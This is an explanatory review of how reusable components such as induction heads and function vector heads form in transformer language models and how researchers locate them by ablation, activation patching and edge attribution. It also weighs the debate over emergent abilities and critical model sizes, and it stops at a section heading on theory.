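# Reusable Internal Components in Neural Networks as Models and Training Data Grow

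## Reusable components and the idea of a critical size

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the network does well on its training data. The trained network often works very well, but it comes without a plan of its parts. A human programmer divides a program into subroutines, such as one that sorts a list and another that looks up a name, and the rest of the program calls them as needed. It is an empirical question whether training produces anything similar inside a network, and whether it does so more often in larger networks with more data.

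Language models, which are networks that continue a text, are well suited to studying reusable components because they do many tasks with a single set of numbers, called parameters, and researchers have trained them at sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. A stock of reusable components could also explain why these models get better at a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside them. Much of its vocabulary comes from the 2020 "Circuits" research programme, which described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

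### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to lower the average loss, and "model size" usually means the number of parameters. The number of training tokens measures how much text the model has processed during training. Developers tend to increase model size and training tokens together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

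*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer architecture in the terms that most later work on components uses. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use anything that earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. A final step converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each candidate next token.

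The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information from one token to another. It contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, then (leaving out a scaling constant) a head adds to token $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big( (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) \big).$$

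The $W$ matrices are parameters. The product of the "query" $W_Q x_i$ and the "key" $W_K x_j$ determines how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$, and the softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one. The other pair of matrices, $W_O W_V$, determines what information the head moves from token $j$ to token $i$. The attention weights and the information moved are therefore computed separately, and an earlier layer can influence either.

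A feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a non-linear function. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that popularized prompting with examples, has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, each with both types of block.

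### What counts as a reusable component

Usage varies between papers, so this section defines four terms. A component is any identifiable part of a network to which someone ascribes a function: an attention head, a neuron, a layer, a set of weights, or a direction in the residual stream. This definition is very broad, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, is just as permissive about what can serve as a unit of explanation. A subroutine is a function that the network computes as one step of a larger task and can use in other tasks. It has no fixed place in the network. A module is a set of components that does one job and whose removal would do little harm to other jobs. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that by itself reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

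It is easy to slide from one of these to another. The circuit for a task may share every one of its heads with the circuits for ten other tasks, in which case it is no module at all. A subroutine may be spread over so many components that nobody can point to it. Anyone who calls a part a *reusable component* makes four claims, and each needs a test of its own:

1. One can locate the part, by naming particular heads, neurons, weights or directions.
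2. It does one describable job, and the description predicts its behaviour on inputs that nobody used in finding it.
3. Removing it harms that job.
4. It serves more than one task.

A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. Removing the first layer of a transformer hurts performance on almost every task, so the layer passes the third and fourth tests even though it has no apparent job that we can describe. A careful study of a single task can show whether a part passes the first three tests, but not whether other tasks reuse it. None of the four tests covers model size, so finding out whether a component needs a large model requires comparing models of different sizes.

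### A worked case: the induction head

The best understood candidate is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It continues a pattern that has occurred before. Given the sequence A B C A, it promotes B as the fifth token, because B followed the first A.

At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream then contains the identities of both the current token and the one before it.

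| Position | Token | What the earlier head writes | Match for a query "follows A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "follows A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "follows B" | no |
| 4 | A | "follows C" | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from what the earlier head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2, which follows an A. The head attends to position 2, reads the token there, B, and raises B's logit by writing a vector into the stream at position 4. If A has not occurred before, the head mostly attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

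In the first layer, the residual stream holds only codes for the tokens themselves, so the key at position 2 can encode that its token is B but not that A came before it. A model with one attention layer therefore relies on cruder, fixed statistical rules, such as "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. They found no induction heads in one-layer models, and theorists have since proved that one layer is not enough for the task unless it is very large.

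Induction heads easily pass the first of the four tests, since one can name the heads. The evidence on the second is unusually good. Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others was no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour: on a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raise that token's logit ("copying").

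This definition is convenient for large models, whose weights are hard to analyse directly, but it covers only literal copying, so evidence of reuse has to come from elsewhere. Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier pair only resembles the present one, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in models of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. Part of the correlation is that induction heads form in a short window early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves. The two-layer model does show modest reuse, since a single first-layer head supplied the keys for several induction heads.

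### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" means that a model gets better at a task by using material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways.

Few-shot accuracy is the more familiar measure. The prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, and the score is the share of correct answers over many such prompts. The token-loss difference uses ordinary text instead of tasks and compares how well the model predicts late and early tokens. Olsson and colleagues take the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. If the loss were 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score would be −0.4, so the geometric average probability of the right token would be about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues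 admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices leave their conclusions unchanged.

The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy can change independently. A news story that keeps repeating an unusual surname becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and a head that copies literally can produce that gain without the model learning a task. Few-shot accuracy counts only the answers, which are a tiny fraction of all tokens, and it depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. The token-loss difference also stays the same when a model improves equally on early and late tokens, even if the model becomes much better overall. The meaning of a claim that a component "drives in-context learning" therefore depends heavily on which measure was used.

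### Three meanings of critical size

A critical size is a model size below which a component does not form for a given training dataset and method. The term covers at least three different situations.

Some components may require a minimum architecture. An induction head needs a second attention layer, regardless of parameter count, and a wide one-layer model can have more parameters than a narrow two-layer one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in small transformers trained to add numbers up to 35 digits long and tested on 40-digit numbers. One-layer models failed the longer sums at every width tried, despite performing perfectly on the lengths used in training.

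There may also be a threshold in parameter count when the training data is fixed. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. They then tested the models' recall of details such as birth dates and employers. With the share of biographies held constant, accuracy stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60% as they grew further.

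The same experiment shows how a threshold in data can be mistaken for a threshold in model size. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies, the critical size fell. When they held the model at 70 million parameters and varied the share instead, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 0.25 and began to climb steadily only above 0.3. The critical size and the critical amount of data lie on the same boundary, and which one an experimenter reports depends on whether they vary the model's size or the share of biographies.

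Longer training does not remove it, at least not at any affordable length. At a share of 0.2 the small model still remembered almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had come round about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that minimises its average loss spends capacity where an extra unit lowers the loss most, and a small model gains more from general web text than from rare facts until the facts become frequent enough to pay their way. (What they measured is stored facts. Nobody looked for a component in these models, so the result is a warning about how to read thresholds and no evidence about components directly.)

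Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between data and size in a more realistic setting. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, re-randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained on a mix of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, repeating this 80 times for each mix. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached at least the level of guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so at 10%. For this skill, increasing the share of relevant data had much the same effect as tripling the number of parameters.

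### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the interest in critical sizes goes back to a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, performance stays at chance as models grow, then rises steeply. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 became the standard example. Its accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

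Wei and colleagues offered one structural reason for a threshold, which is that a task with $l$ successive steps might need a number of layers that grows with $l$. But they also wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and their data support this. On slightly different sets of MMLU subjects, Google DeepMind's Gopher models rose clearly above guessing only at 280 billion parameters, while its Chinchilla model did so at 70 billion with similar total computation, and hence much more text per parameter. They also acknowledged that a strict scoring rule can hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still close to random.

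Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that concession into the main explanation. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy on whole answers} \approx p^{L}.$$

If token errors are independent, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gets all of a ten-token answer right with probability $0.80^{10} \approx 0.11$. At 0.90 the probability is about 0.35, and at 0.99 about 0.90. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sharp rise when only fully correct answers count. Independence is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, but the argument does not need it to hold exactly. A threshold produces the same effect more sharply. *From Approximation to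 Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows as $a \log s + b$ with scale $s$. If the reported ability is 1 when the score exceeds some value $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, it jumps from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score grows smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Wei and colleagues had argued that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they also occur on classification tasks. For Google's LaMDA models, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps on such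 tasks disappeared when they scored the probability assigned to each option (the Brier score) instead of the option chosen.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic. If the sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also point out that a logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. These objections seem right, but they concern what one should care about and do not affect the calculation of $p^L$.

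Scoring rules can create apparent jumps in performance, but they don't explain all of them, because some also appear under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and scored them on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Performance began to rise once the training loss fell below a certain level, under both accuracy and the continuous Brier score. The jumps that Gu and colleagues found in memorised biographies also appear in the loss.

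Zhao and colleagues suggest that both camps were misled by plotting one training run per size. They trained their addition models from hundreds of random seeds (the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data). At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether they could do the longer sums, and the clusters remained when a continuous measure of loss replaced accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome, which a single run is likely to show, switched suddenly from failure to success. Success did require a minimum size, first appearing at three layers when depth varied and at two heads per layer when width varied. Both sizes are smaller than those at which a typical run succeeds, so a critical size estimated from one run per size may be too high.

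In a 2025 analysis described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang fitted curves to two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. They did not find the classic sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because if the position of a jump depends on training data, pooling thousands of models trained on different data would blur it even if every model family had one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

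The shape of the accuracy curve may be the wrong thing to debate when studying components. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in another 2025 paper that Berti and colleagues discuss, argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether something new has emerged. In their view, that requires identifying an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether jumps in behaviour come from changes in particular attention heads. They used Pythia, a set of public models with saved copies from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. For a given prompt, they found the first saved copy that answered correctly and the one just before it, which failed. They then forced the later copy's attention patterns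 onto the earlier one, head by head, and kept the 16 heads with the largest effect. Those patterns alone recovered most of the missing performance on tasks such as repeating a sequence. The jump in behaviour therefore coincided with a change in particular heads, and the intervention is some evidence that the change caused it. The study did not find a sharp critical size. On the repetition task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while at smaller sizes only some ever did. Without an intervention of this kind, a jump in behaviour does not show that a component has appeared, since gradual improvement in parts that smaller models already had could produce the same curve.

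## How researchers find components in a trained model

A large language model can contain more than a thousand attention heads, and nothing in the weights labels them by function. Researchers usually begin with a behavioural score, which measures how closely a head's activity on a test input matches a known pattern. These scores take little compute, because a single run of the model yields one for every head. But a high score does not show that the model relies on the head. To test that, researchers change the head's output and measure how the model's predictions change.

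### Behavioural scores

The standard score for induction heads measures prefix matching. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, draw a random sequence of $n$ tokens and feed the model two copies of it in a row. For a token at position $i$ in the second copy, the earlier occurrence is at position $i-n$, so an ideal induction head attends to position $i-n+1$. The score is the average attention weight on these positions:

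$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}.$$

Suppose $n$ is 4 and a head gives the four correct positions weights of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.85. Its score is 3.50 / 4 = 0.875. A perfect induction head would score 1. At the more usual length of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses random tokens partly to keep the usual word statistics out of the test. Random tokens look nothing like the training data, though, so a high score shows that a head can match prefixes but not how much of what it does on ordinary text is prefix matching.

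Details of the test vary between papers, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times, while Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeat 50 tokens four times. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use two copies of 50 tokens and average over 1,000 such sequences. Olsson and colleagues also report that without a start-of-sequence marker as the first token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores.

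The scores also vary continuously. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 0.3 or higher and that some reached 0.98. Few people would dispute that a head scoring 0.98 is an induction head, but counting one at 0.3 is a matter of convention.

Attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it writes, so a head could attend to the right token and still have no effect on that token's probability. Researchers therefore also measure logit attribution. They multiply the vector that the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result is how much the head adds to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. They subtract the mean, since adding the same amount to all logits changes no probabilities, and set negative values to zero. Then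 they compare the boost to the attended token with the boost to the other tokens in the test sequence.

Logit attribution covers only the direct path from the head to the output. As Aoyama and colleagues note, it misses anything the head contributes through later layers. For example, the previous-token head in the induction circuit contributes by supplying keys to the induction head, so its direct effect on the logits gives almost no indication of its importance.

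In practice the two measures tend to agree on induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found them highly correlated and based their main analysis on prefix matching alone. Crosbie and Shutova also use only prefix matching, on the grounds that many heads irrelevant to induction have high copying scores. There is a check that needs no test input at all. For each head, one can multiply out the matrices that lead from an attended token to the logits and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the result. Positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to raise their own logits, so the ratio

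$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

is close to 1 for a head that copies. Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural copying score correlated well with this ratio in small attention-only models. That gives some reason to trust the behavioural score in large models, where the weights are much harder to interpret.

### Ablation

Ablation disables a component to see what the model loses. Three common ways of disabling a head differ in what replaces its output:

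- Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts.
- Random ablation, in Yin and Steinhardt's version, replaces it with the output of another head picked at random.

Zero ablation is the simplest method but can give misleading results. Suppose a head adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to one entry of the residual stream on every prompt. The later layers developed with that 5 in place, so it acts as a constant in their input. Setting it to zero can push neurons far outside their normal range and ruin the model's output, even though the head carried almost no information about the prompt. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the variation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites earlier advice against zero ablation for this reason. The general problem is that the intervention produces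 activations that never occur in normal use, called off-distribution activations.

Mean ablation can miss important components because the average keeps whatever the prompts have in common. If every prompt is a list of worked examples, a head that detects such lists will look unimportant, since its average output still signals a list. The type of ablation did not change the conclusions of at least two recent studies. Yin and Steinhardt tried all three types, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried zero and mean ablation.

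In a full ablation, removing a head's output can change where later heads attend as well as what information they move. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation, in which they recorded all the attention weights in a normal run, then zeroed one head in a second run while forcing every head to use the recorded weights. In a model with no MLP layers, the remaining calculation is linear, so the ablation subtracts the head's contributions from the logits. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it hides heads that mainly affect where other heads attend, such as previous-token heads, which would look nearly useless by this test.

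Removing any part of a network is likely to do some harm, so an ablation needs a control. The usual one is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. Li and Subramani are stricter. They draw the control from outside the set under test and match it in the number of attention heads and of MLP layers. They then define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the test set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

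If the intact model scores 80%, and removing the control set lowers the score to 70% while removing the test set lowers it to 30%, necessity is 0.5. Comparing only with the intact model would attribute the whole 50-point drop to the test set, including the 10 points that would be lost by removing any set of that size.

The measure of performance can also mislead. When Olsson and colleagues ablated heads that were not induction heads, the token-loss difference usually improved. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from earlier text in the prompt. When ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text helps more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens even though the model has become worse.

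Ablating every head in turn also takes a lot of compute. Larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute, so Olsson and colleagues estimate that the total grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters. Testing a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute. They carried out more than 50,000 ablations, each on 10,000 pieces of text, but only in small models, which is one reason their causal evidence is much weaker for large ones.

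### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with the corresponding activations from another prompt that differs in one respect. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They score the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

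Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted prompt. The experimenter saves a head's output from the clean run, inserts it into the corrupted run and leaves everything else alone. If the difference rises to 2.2, the share of the clean behaviour restored is

$$\frac{2.2-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = \frac{3.2}{4.0} = 80\%.$$

This is much more specific than ablation, because it shows that the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the rest of the model uses that information. Anything the head does identically on both prompts has no effect on the result. A head that helps the model predict that a person's name comes next would score zero, because both prompts call for a name.

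The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures. In Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the giver with a third name, so the model assigns the two original names about equal probability. The same head can restore a different percentage under the two versions because they remove different information.

The result of patching also depends on whether researchers insert clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, or corrupted activations into a clean run. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, so that experiment alone can't distinguish a redundant head from an irrelevant one. Restoring one, however, restores the behaviour. If both heads are necessary, corrupting one destroys the behaviour, and restoring one has little effect.

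When a patched head changes the output, its effect may have passed through any later part of the model. Path patching measures the effect along a chosen route. The experimenter changes one head's output, lets only a chosen set of later heads respond to the change, and measures how their response affects the model's answer. In IOI, "name-mover" heads copy a name from the prompt to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads supply the information that directs them to the correct name. To test this connection, Tigges and colleagues disrupt the S-inhibition heads and let the change reach the output only through the name-movers. They divide the resulting effect by the effect of disrupting every head that could influence the name-movers. A ratio near 100% means the S-inhibition heads account for nearly all the control over the name-movers.

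Path patching tests a hypothesis about what information passes between which components. Researchers must start with a hypothesis because they cannot check every possible route. Tigges and colleagues combine path patching with behavioural scores. They count a head as part of the IOI circuit only if it scores above 10% on the test for its supposed function and path patching shows that removing it lowers the logit difference. Each condition excludes some heads that meet the other, such as a head that copies names without affecting the answer.

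### The function vector score

Induction heads have a simple attention pattern to look for. There is no such pattern for a head that carries a code for the task itself, so Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, defined these heads by a patching experiment. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples ("hot" with "cold", "big" with "small") and average the head's output at the last token. Individual words mostly cancel out in this average, and what the prompts share, including the task, remains.
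2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt and record the probability of the correct answer to the final question.
4. Run it again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the change in that probability.

If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\bar a^t$ the head's average output for task $t$, the effect is

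$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 would be an effect of 0.15. A head's function vector score is its average effect over many prompts and tasks, so a head scores well only if it helps across many of them. Yin and Steinhardt compute the score on 26 tasks and use 19 others for their ablations, so that they don't select heads and judge their importance on the same tasks.

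Todd and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring heads as a group. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they added up the average outputs of the top ten heads for a task and inserted the sum into the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On prompts that contained a question but no examples, this raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. This is good evidence that these heads carry information about the task that the model can use.

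A head could also raise the probability of the correct answer just by promoting words of the right type, such as all French words in a translation task. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the possible answers, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors. Many of the heads also attend to the example answers, much as induction heads would, but some do not show that pattern on repeated random tokens. Anyone who looked only at attention in prompts with examples could therefore easily confuse the two types of head.

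The score is hard to compare between models because shuffling the answers doesn't remove the task completely. A list of French words, for example, still suggests French. GPT-J got 39% of the shuffled prompts right without patching, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 52%. A model that already gets more of these prompts right has less to gain from patching, so its heads can score lower even if they encode the task equally well.

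### Finding whole circuits automatically

A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, called edges. Each edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Even GPT-2 small, which has only 144 attention heads, has 32,491 edges. Patching each edge separately would require running the model once per edge for every prompt.

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The method approximates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ by

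$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L,$$

where $L$ is a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the task and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$, measured on the clean prompt. In words, it multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss. Two forward runs and one backward run of the model are enough to score every edge.

A slope describes the loss only near one point, so an estimate based on it can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose the loss is 0 whenever an activation is above 1 and rises by one unit for every unit below 1. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting it raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as the method's known failure mode, in which it underestimates an edge's effect wherever the loss is locally flat.

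Hanna and colleagues' remedy is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It averages the slope over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts as sequences of token vectors. In the toy example, taking the activation itself as the thing that moves, $m=5$ gives points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the lowest point and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.2. Multiplied by the change of −3, this gives an estimated effect of 0.6. The true value is 1, but 0.6 is enough to put the edge on the list. Hanna and colleagues also use $m=5$, which keeps the cost low.

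The next step is to choose a circuit from the scored edges. Tigges and colleagues add edges greedily in order of absolute score. They use a binary search over circuit sizes, from a single edge to 5% of the model's edges, to find the smallest circuit built this way that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. A different ranking of the edges could produce a smaller circuit that works just as well.

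To check how much performance a circuit keeps, they test its faithfulness. They run the model on the clean prompt but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is now the resulting score, $b$ the whole model's score on the clean prompt and $b'$ its score on the corrupted prompt, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

The calculation is the same as in the patching example, so a circuit that kept a logit difference of 2.2 would have a faithfulness of 0.8. The test is demanding because most circuits contain only a few percent of the edges, and all the other edges carry the wrong information.

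Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as the original method's on every task, and sometimes much more faithful. On a subject-verb agreement task, the original method missed a crucial edge into the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they could include 1,000 edges. Neither approximation fully replaces actual patching, though. On IOI, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while edges chosen by actual patching quickly got above 0.8.

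All these methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. Such a prompt is easy to write for a sentence about John and Mary but hard to write for an ordinary paragraph, which helps explain why so much research on circuits uses the same few artificial tasks.

### Sources of error

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The faithfulness test shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but other parts of the model may also contribute, including some that make the correct answer less likely. Leaving out a head that lowers performance can even make a circuit look better. Hanna and colleagues suspected that this had happened in a task about word categories, where one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit and real patching did not. Checking completeness properly would mean ablating many combinations of parts and comparing how the circuit and the whole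 model respond. According to Tigges and colleagues, researchers seldom do this because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

Different methods can also produce different circuits. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The apparent overlap between two tasks may therefore depend more on the method than on the tasks, and comparisons are only meaningful within one method.

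Ablation studies are harder to interpret because heads of different types are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt found that the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. The top 2% of each type hardly overlapped, but the overlap grows as an experiment removes more heads, up to 20% of the total. The harm from removing "induction heads" may therefore come from function vector heads among them.

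Their solution is "ablation with exclusion". To remove $n$ induction heads, they take the $n$ with the highest induction scores that are not in the top 2% by function vector score, and they do the reverse for function vector heads. With this control, much of the apparent effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy disappeared. The method doesn't show what the excluded heads do, since a head that ranks highly on both scores might do either job or both. It also depends on the 2% cutoff, because a head at the 97th percentile is not excluded.

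Self-repair makes ablation underestimate a head's importance. When one head is removed, others may make up for part of its contribution in the same run. Suppose head A normally adds 2.0 to the correct logit and head B adds 0.2, but B adds 1.5 when A is gone. The total falls from 2.2 to 1.5, so the ablation shows an effect of 0.7 for a head that was contributing 2.0. Olsson and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that an MLP layer relies on two heads but works reasonably well with one. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing. Removing several similar heads together can help reveal their importance, as can comparing the ablation effect with the head's logit attribution in the intact model.

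This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. If larger models have more spare heads, removing any one head could have less effect in them even though the underlying mechanism is the same. Heads also replace one another during training. Tigges and colleagues saw heads lose their function while performance on the task held steady. They consider self-repair a plausible contributor but did not test it.

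Cut-offs cause trouble of a more mundane kind. Following Todd and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt treat the top 2% of heads by each score as the induction heads and function vector heads of a model. The number of heads that this selects varies a great deal:

| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | 2% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 48 | about 1 |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 384 | about 8 |
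| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | 128 | about 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 1,200 | 24 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 1,024 | about 20 |

The number of heads in the top 2% does not always rise with model size. Pythia 1B has fewer but wider heads than Pythia 410M, so 2% is about three heads in Pythia 1B and eight in Pythia 410M. Removing 2% of heads is therefore a different intervention in each model. Removing a fixed number of heads would also differ between them, because it would be a different share of each model's heads.

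Choosing the top 2% of heads by function vector score also selects heads in every model, even one in which no head carries a task code. A study of whether a component needs a minimum model size therefore has to report the scores themselves or use a fixed threshold that heads in a small model can fail to reach.

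## Theory: how large a network must be to form a component

Experiments can show the size at which a component first appeared under a given training method, but only a proof can show that no smaller network could contain it. A small network may lack a component because no setting of its weights would produce one, or because training finds other weights that lower the average loss more. Proofs about the induction task mostly address the first explanation, while more recent theories about rare skills address the second.

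### One layer against two

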